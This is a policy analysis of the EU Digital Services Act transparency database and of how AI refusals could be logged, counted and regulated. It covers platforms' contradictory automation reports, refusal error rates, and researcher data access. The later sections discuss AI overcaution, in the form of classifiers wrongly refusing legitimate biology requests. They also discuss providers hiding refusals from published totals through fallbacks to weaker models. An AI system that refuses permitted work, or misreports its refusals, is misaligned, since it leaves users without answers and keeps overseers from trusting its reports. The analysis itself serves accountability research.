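*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) covers a longer period but fewer companies. It analyses all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and finds that the platforms mostly ignored optional fields. None of the eight recorded the language of the content, although they need to know it to assign moderators and sell advertisements. YouTube added a keyword to 83% of its statements, but the keyword was always "other". YouTube explained that it had not finished matching its own rules to the Commission's list.

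Some of the faults came from the form itself. A platform that suspended an account could not select "account" as what it had restricted, so Facebook and Instagram put more than half of their records under "other". The date field could hold either the day a user posted a message or the day they opened their account, so researchers measuring how quickly a platform acted could not always tell which date they were measuring from.

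### Contradictions about automation

The DSA also requires platforms to publish transparency reports on the same activity. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared these reports with the database, and most of the contradictions they found concerned automation.

X, formerly Twitter, had the largest discrepancy between its statements to the database and its own report. In all 466,400 statements it submitted to the database, X said it had used no automation to find content or decide what to do about it. In its own report, which covered an overlapping 54-day period, X said it had used automation in 36.5% of 56,000 actions on content and 74.3% of about 2 million actions on accounts. X also explained in the report that its software sometimes acts on content without human review.

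Other details made the database entries hard to believe. X recorded every decision as taken on the day the content appeared, which would be unlikely if all the work were done by hand. It classed 99.8% of the items as synthetic media, a label for content such as AI-generated images, but in its report the most common content violations were violent speech and abuse.

X's report also listed over four times as many actions as the database. That gap is weaker evidence because X attributed 95% of its account actions to spam and platform manipulation, some of which the spam exemption may cover. The exemption does not explain how all the remaining statements could be free of automation.

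Facebook and Instagram also contradicted themselves, though less obviously. In their reports, the platforms said they had automatically removed 94% and 98%, respectively, of the violating content they took down. In the database, neither marked any decision as fully automated, and both marked nearly all of them as "partially automated". The figures agree only if "partially" and "fully" mean the same thing. Meta, which owns both platforms, may have chosen "partially automated" because people regularly check the accuracy of its systems. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci disagree with that reading because no person takes part in the individual decision.

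TikTok's figures differed in the opposite direction. It reported removing 45% of content automatically, but the share in the database was 95%. The report covered only September 2023, so the periods overlapped very little, though it would be surprising if TikTok's methods had changed so much in a few weeks.

Snapchat made a smaller error when it attributed a few hundred decisions to "trusted flaggers", which are organizations that regulators appoint to report illegal content. Regulators had not yet appointed any. Snapchat had probably confused them with its own programme of the same name.

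### What changed in 2025

Those findings describe the first months of a new system. On July 1, 2025, the Commission introduced standard templates for transparency reports and changed the database's categories to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested these changes on the same eight platforms, using 630.27 million statements from the second half of 2025.

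They compared two counts of the actions each platform had taken on its own initiative under its terms, one from the database and one from the platform's report. The two counts should in principle be equal.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report | Report compared with database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 7% fewer |
| Instagram | 53.09 million | 55.92 million | 5% more |
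| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million | 9% more |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 53% more |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | About 27 times as many |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | About 29 times as many |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | About 180 times as many |
| X | None | 20.87 million | No comparison possible |

Spam could also explain part of these gaps, since the reports cover moderation that requires no statement, but it seems unlikely to explain all of them. For example, YouTube's two counts of removed advertisements were almost identical, which suggests that the company reports moderation of advertisements differently from moderation of users' videos and comments.

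Instagram's report and the database differed by only 5% in their counts of the platform's own-initiative actions, and by 9% for actions following ordinary reports of illegal content. But the report listed 476 actions prompted by trusted flaggers, and the database had 208. An auditor who checked only the totals would have missed this discrepancy, because a few hundred cases barely affect a total of 53 million. Instagram also still marked none of its decisions as fully automated, despite reporting extensive automation elsewhere.

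The database contained 1.76 million Snapchat actions on reports of illegal content, while Snapchat's transparency report listed 2,961. The difference may be because one system counts every user complaint as a legal notice and the other does not.

X had barely improved. It submitted about 220,000 statements in six months, fewer than in the first 100 days of the database, and almost none in the first eight weeks. After that, the typical statement arrived a month late. Nearly all the statements were still about synthetic media, which X had supposedly moderated by hand on the day it appeared. But X's report was among the most complete of the eight. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci rated the quality of X's database entries 1.00 and its report 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment, but a gap this wide supports their suspicion that separate teams prepare the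 entries and the report.

Reporting improved somewhat. TikTok's automation figures were now roughly consistent, and it filled in more of the form than any other platform. Snapchat used an optional field to show that 28.9% of the content it removed under its terms was also illegal. Templates made the reports easier to compare with software, although YouTube put a link to a PDF where its user numbers should have been.

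The new categories may have made platforms rely even more on a vague catch-all category. In 2023, the most common category on five of the eight platforms was "scope of platform service", which covered unrelated matters from nudity to language requirements. The Commission renamed it "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". It also removed the category for pornography, so "adult sexual material" is now only an optional keyword. By September 2026, "other violation" was the most common category in the whole database.

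Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci recommend that the Commission define terms such as "fully automated" precisely and have software check each report against the template before publication. Such checks would catch a missing number or a wrong country code, but not X's entries on automation, since "not automated" is a valid answer.

### Are poor records worth having?

Critics can point out that much of the text tells users nothing and that the category "other" is used more often than any specific one. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements to assess how observable the database makes moderation. The question in its title is fair, because a researcher can count a platform's removals exactly without learning why it removed any particular post.

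The system also creates work for everyone involved. Platforms have to translate their rules into the Commission's categories, and the largest had only a few months to do so before the launch. Researchers have to handle about four terabytes of daily files. The Commission limits how long it keeps records available, partly to reduce its computing load. Regulators must interpret explanations in several languages, and Kaushal and colleagues doubt that public bodies have the technical capacity to keep up with the companies.

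A more basic objection is that companies can use disclosure to look compliant. A platform that sends the same sentence millions of times has still filled in the mandatory field. Kaushal and colleagues warn that outsiders can study moderation only as far as platforms let them.

Despite their faults, these records exposed things that polished transparency reports had hidden. X's transparency report seemed detailed and coherent on its own. The contradiction appeared because X also had to describe each decision separately, in a format that let other people add them up. The database also showed how much moderation takes place on shopping sites, which earlier research on social media had largely ignored. Both groups of researchers who documented its faults still regard it as a major advance on what was public before.

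That reply is persuasive, but public exposure has achieved less than its defenders might have hoped. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci made X's contradiction public in December 2023, the same month the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over content moderation. Two years later, X was still submitting the same implausible entries, and Meta had not changed its answer on automation.

A contradiction between a platform's report and its database entries also does not show which is false. X's report is more believable than its database entries, but outsiders cannot confirm either. Tessa and colleagues, whose work Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci build on, proposed comparing both with the platform's internal data, which the public cannot access.

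The DSA's record suggests that reasons for AI refusals are better logged in coded fields with strict definitions than in long explanations. Platforms wrote almost nothing useful in the 5,000 characters they were allowed, while a question about automation with three possible answers exposed inaccurate reporting by several of them. The record also suggests checking the log against a separate count, such as published totals, because without one the log may be wrong for years before anyone notices.

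### A statement of reasons for the refused virus genome

The form can be tried on a chatbot's refusal, though whether these duties apply to chatbots is a separate legal question. Suppose the biologist sends her genome to the laboratory company's assistant, and an input classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocks the request. The company has not set up a fallback, so she receives no answer. The entries below are invented but follow the Commission's current form as closely as possible.

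| Item in the statement | Entry for the refused request | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of restriction | "Partial suspension" of the service is the closest option | No |
| Countries covered | All countries in the European Economic Area | Yes, but it adds little |
| Duration | Begins and ends on the day of the request | Partly; a blank end date would mean "indefinite" |
| Facts relied on | A classifier scored the request above its threshold for biological harm before the model replied | Yes |
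| Source of the case | The provider's own initiative | Yes, but nearly every refusal would have the same entry |
| Automated detection and decision | Yes; fully automated | Yes, but nearly every refusal would have the same entry |
| Legal or contractual ground | Incompatible with the provider's terms | Not if the terms allow the request |
| Explanation of the ground | The request resembles work that the biology rules restrict | Partly |
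| Category | "Risk for public security" or "other violation" | Partly; there is no category for biological harm |
| Type and date of content | Text, sent that day | Yes |
| Identifier | The provider's request ID | Yes |
| Redress | Feedback button, customer support or verification programme | Yes in her notice; the database has no field for it |

The first row fails because the DSA was written for platforms that restrict something a user has already provided, such as a post or an account, whereas an AI system that refuses withholds an answer that does not exist yet. Nobody has hidden or deleted the biologist's genome, and "suspension" is misleading because she can send another request immediately. The form also has no option for an answer from a weaker model, or for one that the provider has deliberately made worse.

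The form allows only two grounds for a decision, that the content is illegal or that it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic's biology classifier has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are neither, and the provider would sometimes have to accuse the biologist of a violation she had not committed. A form for refusals would need another option, such as "blocked as a precaution".

The entries on automation produced the most revealing results for social media, but they would be almost useless for AI refusals. Software makes nearly every refusal, so a block by the classifier and a refusal written by the model would both be recorded as "fully automated", and the form has no field for the component that decided. The provider could name the component in the free text, as in the table, but the early DSA records suggest that providers would soon use template text instead.

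Responsibility for a refusal is also harder to record, because the database attributes each statement to one platform. If the laboratory company had told its assistant to discuss only the company's software, and the model had declined for that reason, the entry would need to show that Anthropic's model applied the company's rule. The ground for the refusal would be the company's instructions, which the biologist cannot look up.

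The explanation of the ground is worth keeping, though it is hard to write truthfully. It could name the rule the classifier is meant to enforce, but the provider would usually have to say that it had not tested what triggered the classifier.

Account limits fit the form much better than single refusals do. If OpenAI suspends a developer's access for seven days over suspicious cybersecurity requests, the restriction is a suspension with start and end dates, and the ground is a policy covering the developer's conduct. The developer could see from the statement that the account was suspended, which OpenAI's current error code does not make clear.

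## What published totals of refusals would show

Most people would see a refusal log only as totals in a transparency report, like the ones social networks publish about the posts they remove. Those reports have grown more detailed since 2018, and AI companies have begun to publish their own.

### What moderation reports count

In May 2018, a coalition of organizations, advocates and academics wrote the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. The coalition wanted platforms to notify affected users, let them appeal, and publish figures. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* describes these figures as the numbers of posts removed and accounts suspended for breaking a platform's rules. Those counts show how much a platform intervened, but readers can't tell from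 them how often its decisions were right.

The DSA made such reports mandatory and expanded them. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that online services have had to report at least once a year since February 2024, and the largest platforms every six months. Companies could choose their own format until July 2025, when the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) became compulsory. Each report and any corrected versions must stay public for at least five years, much longer than the Commission keeps individual statements of reasons online.

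In the template, a platform reports separately on government orders, users' reports of illegal content, and measures it took on its own initiative. It splits its own measures by type of violation and by type of restriction, such as removing a post, demoting it or closing an account. For complaints, it gives the number received, how many decisions it upheld or reversed, and the median time to decide.

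The template also requires three error rates for automated moderation, with separate rows for each classifier:

- **Accuracy:** the share of all decisions, whether to act or not, that were right
- **Precision:** the share of the system's removals that were right
- **Recall:** the share of violating items that the system caught

The first reports on these templates show why readers need all three measures. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy, 86% precision and 0.15% recall for content posted by users. If the three figures describe the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and the system caught roughly one in 670 of them. A system that removed nothing would have almost the same accuracy. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, presumably rounded, and 52% recall. Its system could miss nearly half of the violating posts and still be right almost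 every time because so few posts break the rules.

YouTube's recall may reflect an odd method of calculation rather than a useless classifier, since YouTube reported 99.96% for advertisements. The Commission's instructions may add to the confusion by asking for all three rates "for automatically removed content", because recall also depends on the content that the system failed to remove. Platforms must describe their method, but they choose it themselves.

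The largest platforms must also break these rates down by language, which could expose a classifier that works well in English and badly in Estonian. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country instead, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and X covered seven of the EU's 24 official languages.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish totals for accounts, government requests and child-safety reports. Neither company's transparency page gives the number of requests its models refused or the reasons for those refusals.

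For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. For the same months, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists enforcement actions such as closing accounts, sending warnings, blocking search results and removing forum posts, but it does not list declining to answer.

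Both companies also publish DSA reports. Like the form for statements of reasons, the template for these reports has no entry for refusals, so a company that wanted to include them would have to put them under another heading. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the law. In the overview, Anthropic describes the model's training and prompt classifiers as "safety-by-design protections", separate from the moderation it reports. It also says the templates are "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

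OpenAI has also had to report some actions under categories that don't quite fit. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, it files warnings to users under suspension of the service, so anyone who took that column literally would overestimate how many people lost access. The company counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the associated account adds two to the total.

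These reports can also be vague about errors. In its DSA report for 2024, OpenAI described a new version of its moderation model as 42% better than the old one on an internal test that combined precision and recall. Because that figure is relative, it doesn't show how many of the new model's decisions were still wrong.

System cards cover refusals in more depth, but much of their evidence comes from test prompts. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Like the benchmark rates that outside researchers measure, these test results don't show how often real users are affected. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's classifiers caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely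 to trigger than those on Opus 5. It didn't give a rate for any of the three models.

Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology fallbacks. This is closer to a figure broken down by cause, because it concerns a single classifier. But readers can't tell from the percentage how common the fallbacks were. An 85% cut could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.02% to 0.003%.

Outside pressure on AI companies to disclose more has so far focused on things other than refusals. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, although many of the indicators had also been replaced. One new indicator covers statistics on how often a company enforces its acceptable use policy. It replaced older indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement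 decisions and allow appeals. None of the 100 is specifically about refusals, so the index gives companies little reason to count them.

### Three services with the same total

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests in a month, and its rules prohibit 1,000 of them. A classifier blocks 900 of the prohibited requests (90%) and wrongly blocks 4,995 of the other 999,000 (0.5%). The service therefore refuses 5,895 requests, and only about 15% of those refusals are correct.

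The classifier scores much better on other measures, with 90% recall and 99.5% accuracy. A company could truthfully publish both figures while 85% of its refusals were wrong. This is possible because the base rate, the share of all requests that are prohibited, is low, as in the example with Grok's refusal rates.

A company that published only its total of 5,895 refusals would reveal none of this. The table compares this service, A, with two other invented services that have the same total.

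| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Prohibited requests | 1,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct refusals | 900 | 5,800 | 5,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 4,995 | 95 | 895 |
| **Total refusals** | **5,895** | **5,895** | **5,895** |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 15% | 98% | 85% |
| Prohibited requests answered | 100 | 200 | 15,000 |

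Service A frustrates thousands of legitimate users, B works well, and C lets three quarters of prohibited requests through. If the services published their total requests alongside their refusals, readers could identify C, which refuses only 0.03% of requests, but they couldn't tell A from B, which both refuse 0.59%.

Reviewers can estimate the share of refusals that were correct by checking a random sample by hand. If they drew 400 of Service A's refusals and compared each request with the rules, they would expect to find about 61 correct refusals, and could then estimate that between 12% and 19% of all the service's refusals were correct. A sample of the same size from Service B would contain about 394 correct refusals. A service with five million refusals wouldn't need a much larger sample, so checking takes a modest amount of work even for a big company.

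The number of prohibited requests that got an answer is much harder to estimate. Service A let through 994,105 requests, and only about one in 10,000 of them was prohibited. If reviewers checked 1,000 at random, they would find no prohibited ones about nine times out of ten. They could check more of the requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold and weight the results accordingly, but they could still miss prohibited requests that the classifier had rated as harmless. In the DSA template, platforms are asked for a similar estimate, such as the share of all views that went to violating content.

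In the example so far, the classifier has made every refusal. Suppose the main model in Service A also writes 2,000 refusals, bringing the total to 7,895. As with GPT-5.5's refusals of biology tasks, a regulator would need to know how many refusals came from each component to know what to ask the company to change. The regulator would also need a separate sample of refusals from each component, because a far larger share of the model's refusals than the classifier's might be correct.

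Appeal outcomes show whether a company corrects its mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many it makes. Anthropic reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate could be higher or lower than either figure because, as with the EU's dispute bodies, the people who appeal are not a random sample. In Service A, 85% of all refusals were wrong, but if 100 wrongly refused users and 100 rightly refused users complained, accurate reviewers would reverse only half of the appealed decisions. People probably complain even less about a single refused answer than about a lost account.

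### How a total can change when the service does not

A company can change what it counts. Anthropic's figure for the first half of 2026 is more than 16 times the 690,000 banned accounts it reported for the first half of 2025. But the page for 2025 linked bans to the usage policy, while the later page also mentions Anthropic's consumer terms, commercial terms and policy on supported countries. Some of the increase may come from bans that the earlier total left out, but readers can't tell how much without a breakdown.

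Changing the rules can have an even larger effect on error rates. If Service A extended its rules to prohibit the 4,995 harmless requests it had been blocking by mistake, all its refusals would count as correct and its precision would rise from 15% to 100%, but the same users would still get no answer. Reports on refusals should therefore publish error rates alongside the rules that reviewers applied. They should also explain changes that affect how the figures are calculated, as the DSA template requires platforms to do.

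Repeated requests inflate the total and can push the share of correct refusals up or down. If everyone Service A wrongly blocked tried twice more and was blocked each time, the total would rise to 15,885 and the share of correct refusals would fall below 6%, although no additional person had been refused. If one attacker instead ran a script that sent 10,000 prohibited prompts and the classifier blocked them all, the share would jump from 15% to 69%, and legitimate users would be no better off. Publishing the number of accounts affected would help readers spot both cases.

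A provider can also lower its total by leaving out fallbacks. If Service A began passing 4,000 of its flagged requests to a weaker model and counted only the rest, it would report 1,895 refusals, a fall of two thirds, even though its classifier had flagged the same requests. Deliberately weakened answers, such as those Anthropic first planned for Fable 5, would also be left out of the total.

Refusals that the model writes are the easiest to omit, since most providers give them no code. A company could train its main model to decline everything its classifier now blocks, switch off the classifier, and report no refusals.

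### A minimal table of figures

A provider could prevent most of these misreadings by regularly publishing the figures below. It should report them separately for each broad area of its rules, because a wrongful refusal rate that seems reasonable for biological weapons might be far too high for copyright.

| Figure | What a reader could conclude | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received, and the number of accounts refused | How often the service refuses, and whether a few accounts cause most refusals | Whether the refusals were right |
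| Refusals by deciding component | Whether to question the account limits, the classifier or the model's training | Whether another component would also have refused |
| Refusals by outcome: blocked, declined in text, sent to a weaker model or deliberately weakened | Whether a fall in blocked requests only reflects more fallbacks | How much worse the weaker answers were |
| Refusals by rule, under fixed codes | Which rules affect the most requests, and whether they serve safety or commercial purposes | What triggered each refusal |
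| Share of a random sample of refusals that the rules required, with the sample size | Roughly how many refusals were false positives | Whether the rules are reasonable |
| Estimated number of prohibited requests answered, with the method | Whether a drop in refusals came with more dangerous answers | Dangerous requests that reviewers failed to recognize |
| Complaints received and decisions reversed | Whether users can get mistakes corrected | Mistakes that nobody reported |
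| Changes to rules, codes and counting methods | Whether two periods are comparable | Whether the provider listed every change |

The random sample is the most valuable addition to a bare total, because readers can multiply the total by the share of sampled refusals that broke the provider's own rules to estimate how many requests it wrongly refused. A low share of correct refusals wouldn't prove that a classifier was badly designed, since Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives in biology because it believed that misuse could be catastrophic. If the figure were public, biologists and regulators could at least debate whether there were too many false positives.

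US mortgage lending shows what fixed reason codes can add. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most large lenders report every application to regulators. For each denial, they choose up to four reasons from a short list that includes credit history, debt-to-income ratio, collateral and "other". Regulators then publish an edited dataset with one line per application, leaving out credit scores, addresses and whatever the lender typed under "other". Because lenders share the same codes, anyone can compare how often two banks cite credit history, or how often one bank denies applicants of different races who have similar incomes. But nobody can tell from the public data whether credit history was the real reason for a denial, or whether the applicant's score justified it. AI providers could agree on a common list of codes and publish refusals the same way. They would have to remove the prompts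 to protect users' privacy, so outsiders could find suspicious patterns but would need the full records to explain them.

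## Which laws let regulators and researchers see refusal records

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", making it the first generative AI service to fall under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a newer count of 185.6 million. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

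Legislators finished the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they wrote no rule for an AI system that refuses to answer. Whether outsiders can use the law to see refusal records depends on how regulators and courts apply definitions meant for social networks and search engines.

### How much of ChatGPT the designation covers

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) leaves open whether the new duties extend to the chat function. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, so it could also treat ChatGPT's search separately from its chat function. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function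 could count as one.

This matters for refusals because a request can be blocked before it's clear whether it would have involved a search. Suppose the biologist asks ChatGPT, instead of Claude, how her virus genome differs from a known strain. ChatGPT normally decides for itself whether to search the web, but it never makes that decision if a classifier blocks her prompt first. A rule limited to searches could therefore leave out many refusals. The broader reading makes more sense, since a check that can prevent a search is part of how the search service works.

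Even on the broader reading, the Commission's designation covers only ChatGPT. It does not cover OpenAI's API, so it may not help customers of a company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model. It also does not help Claude's users unless the Commission designates Claude.

### Does a refusal require a statement of reasons?

Article 17 of the DSA requires statements of reasons only from hosting services, which store information provided by users at the users' request. The Commission has decided that ChatGPT is a search engine, but the DSA does not make clear whether search engines are hosting services.

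Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a host. They respond to Hacker and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that a chatbot can't be a host because the model produces the text, not the user. Under EU case law, a host can lose its status by promoting users' content, and writing the content goes further than promoting it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers don't qualify as hosted content, but point out that users provide the prompts and expect ChatGPT to keep them, since people return to old conversations. Their clearest example is custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also classes ChatGPT's search function as hosting, because it stores users' feedback to personalize results.

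Even if ChatGPT is a host, Article 17 applies to a refusal only if the refusal counts as one of the restrictions the article covers. The closest one in the DSA text from the Council of the European Union is suspension or termination of the service "in whole or in part".

The best argument for including refusals relies on the words "in part", because OpenAI has withheld part of its service from the biologist over something she submitted. OpenAI already stretches the category of service suspension in its DSA reports by including warnings to users.

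The main argument against treating a single refusal as a suspension of service under the Digital Services Act (DSA) is that the user can send another prompt immediately. The DSA also defines content moderation as action against information "provided by recipients of the service", which doesn't cover text that a model hasn't written yet.

The argument that Article 17 covers refusals is stronger for input classifiers, which act on the user's own text, than for output classifiers. An output classifier blocks text that the model wrote, so Article 17 probably doesn't apply. Article 17 also fits poorly when a provider blocks a harmless prompt as a precaution, because the prompt is neither illegal nor against the provider's terms. But if ChatGPT is a host and OpenAI suspends the biologist's account because her prompts broke its terms, OpenAI owes her a statement of reasons.

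The wording better fits the narrower reading, under which most individual refusals need no statement. Courts have had little chance to consider this. As of February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, no court had interpreted even the DSA's definition of a search engine in a case about generative AI.

Article 24(5) requires only "providers of online platforms" to file with the public database. Other paragraphs of the article also mention search engines, so leaving them out of this one looks deliberate. As a search engine, ChatGPT does not have to file.

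Custom GPTs could be an exception. Lorente and Gardhouse consider them an online platform because any registered user can find and use the public ones. If they are right, OpenAI might have to file a statement when it removes a custom GPT. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor and ancillary feature, which the DSA exempts. Under either view, OpenAI would not have to file a statement for refusing the biologist's request, because it does not publish her prompt.

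Article 14 is more useful for finding out what the rules are. It requires every intermediary service, including search engines, to explain in its terms how it restricts what users provide, including the tools and algorithms it uses to do so. The service must apply those restrictions objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression. From January, OpenAI must also publish its terms in the official languages of all the EU countries where it offers ChatGPT. Users could look up a rule, but they wouldn't know whether it caused a particular refusal.

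### Risk assessments, audits and public reports

From January, OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" of ChatGPT at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in Article 34 include illegal content, threats to public security and health, and harm to fundamental rights such as freedom of information and non-discrimination. OpenAI must consider how its moderation systems affect each of these risks.

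A classifier that blocks virology questions could appear twice in such an assessment, because it may reduce the risk to public security but also limit access to information. OpenAI must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request, so regulators could see refusal rates if OpenAI used them to judge these risks. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) expects these assessments to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because models and features change quickly.

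An independent auditor must then check OpenAI's compliance with the DSA at least once a year, at the company's expense. Under Article 37, OpenAI must give the auditor access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer its questions. The auditing firm cannot have sold OpenAI other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", OpenAI has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to set out what it will do or justify not following them.

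An auditor could examine refusal logs when checking whether OpenAI's safeguards reduce risks without restricting rights too much. But if Article 17 doesn't cover individual refusals, the auditor has no duty to check whether OpenAI gives the true reason for each one, and OpenAI could receive a positive audit without recording what caused any of them.

One of the two kinds of document that Article 42 makes public is the regular transparency report on content moderation, which OpenAI must now publish every six months instead of once a year. The first report is due within two months of the new duties taking effect, or by about March 2027. OpenAI doesn't have to break down its error rates by language, because that duty applies to very large platforms, not search engines.

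The other is a set of risk documents: the assessment, the measures OpenAI took, the audit report and OpenAI's response to the audit. OpenAI must send these to regulators as soon as they are complete, but has three months after receiving the audit report to publish them. The first audit could take until early 2028, so the public might not see any of these documents before that spring.

Article 42(5) also lets OpenAI remove information from the risk documents before publication if the company considers that publishing it might reveal confidential material, create significant weaknesses in the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. OpenAI must still send the complete documents to the Commission and the Irish regulator, with its reasons for each removal. For example, it could publish that it screens biology requests but disclose only to regulators the score at which its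 classifier blocks them.

This form of graded disclosure is already law. OpenAI can remove material without permission, so the public depends on regulators to object if it removes too much. The clause covers only the risk documents, so OpenAI couldn't use it to leave an embarrassing error rate out of its half-yearly moderation reports.

### What regulators can ask for

ChatGPT's regulators are the Commission and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU company is in Ireland. Article 40 of the DSA lets either regulator demand the data it needs to check compliance with the DSA. Both can also require OpenAI to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. The Commission can also inspect the company's offices, copy records and question staff. OpenAI can be fined for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Fines for breaching the DSA can reach 6% of global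 annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026).

These powers are broad enough to cover refusal logs. If OpenAI told the Commission that its biology safeguards rarely affected legitimate research, officials could ask for the underlying logs and have experts check a sample. But officials can use the data only to monitor compliance with the DSA, so they couldn't pass the logs to a journalist or use them to settle a biologist's complaint about one answer.

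### A researcher's request, step by step

Article 40 also gives outside researchers a way to obtain data that a company does not publish. Suppose a university team suspects that ChatGPT wrongly refuses health and biology questions more often in smaller EU languages. The team wants six months of refusal records showing the date, language, deciding component, rule and outcome, and a random sample of the prompts.

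The team must first link its question to a systemic risk. Unequal access to health information should qualify, as it affects non-discrimination and public health. A study of refusals that protect a company's commercial interests, such as blocks on building rival models, would be harder to justify because competition is not on the DSA's list of risks. The biologist couldn't use this procedure just to find out why ChatGPT refused her own request.

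Next, the team would look for the data it needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets the detailed rules for these requests. It requires each company to publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers can also request data that isn't in the catalogue. The regulation's examples include data on moderation systems, records of changes to them, and archives of moderated content. AI model refusals are not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

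The team then applies through an online portal that the Commission runs, either to its own country's regulator or directly to Coimisiún na Meán. It must satisfy seven conditions:

- every researcher has an affiliation with a research organization, such as a university
- the researchers are independent of commercial interests
- the application discloses who is funding the work
- the team can keep the data secure and protect personal information
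- the data and the time requested are necessary and proportionate
- the research serves the purposes that the DSA allows
- the team will publish its results free of charge

The prompts are the hardest data to justify requesting, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their work. The team would have to name its legal basis for handling personal data and show that it had assessed the risks. It might get the coded records more easily if it didn't ask for the prompts, but then it couldn't judge which refusals were wrong.

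Coimisiún na Meán has 80 working days to decide on the application, and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and form of access. For sensitive data, it can require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse the records but cannot freely take copies away. Its operator must log who opens which records. The regulator also publishes a summary of the request, including what data the team asked for.

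OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data, or that sharing it would create significant weaknesses in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give the team suitable data. OpenAI might argue that detailed records would show attackers where its classifier is weak, and offer to remove the scores.

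The regulator has another 15 days to decide. For a security objection, it must consider how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the planned form of access already prevents it. Commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions but not automatic refusal. If OpenAI still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense, though the regulator does not have to take part. The regulator's decision stands if mediation fails.

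OpenAI could also go to court. The law firm Matheson advises that a company may need to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all, and that the time limits for appealing are short. Even without a court case, the deadlines from application to the end of mediation add up to almost eight months.

If the team succeeds, OpenAI must provide the documentation the team needs to understand the data, such as codebooks and records of changes. This matters for refusals because a code can change meaning when the company retrains a classifier. If providing the documentation would create a serious security weakness, OpenAI must tell the regulator and, where possible, offer an alternative.

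The most damaging objection could be that the data does not exist. This is a possible justification under the Commission's regulation, and nothing in the procedure requires a company to create records for researchers. If OpenAI never recorded which component made each refusal, the team couldn't obtain that information under Article 40. A company could therefore avoid scrutiny by keeping a poorer log, unless another law required it to keep a better one.

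### How the procedure has worked so far

The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a team that requested data from TikTok on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. The team applied to the Dutch regulator and received its answer from the Irish one nearly four months later, on February 19, 2026. The application had failed five of the seven conditions, including those on independence and data security. Two members of the team had taken part in an earlier pilot on this kind of data access, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the result.

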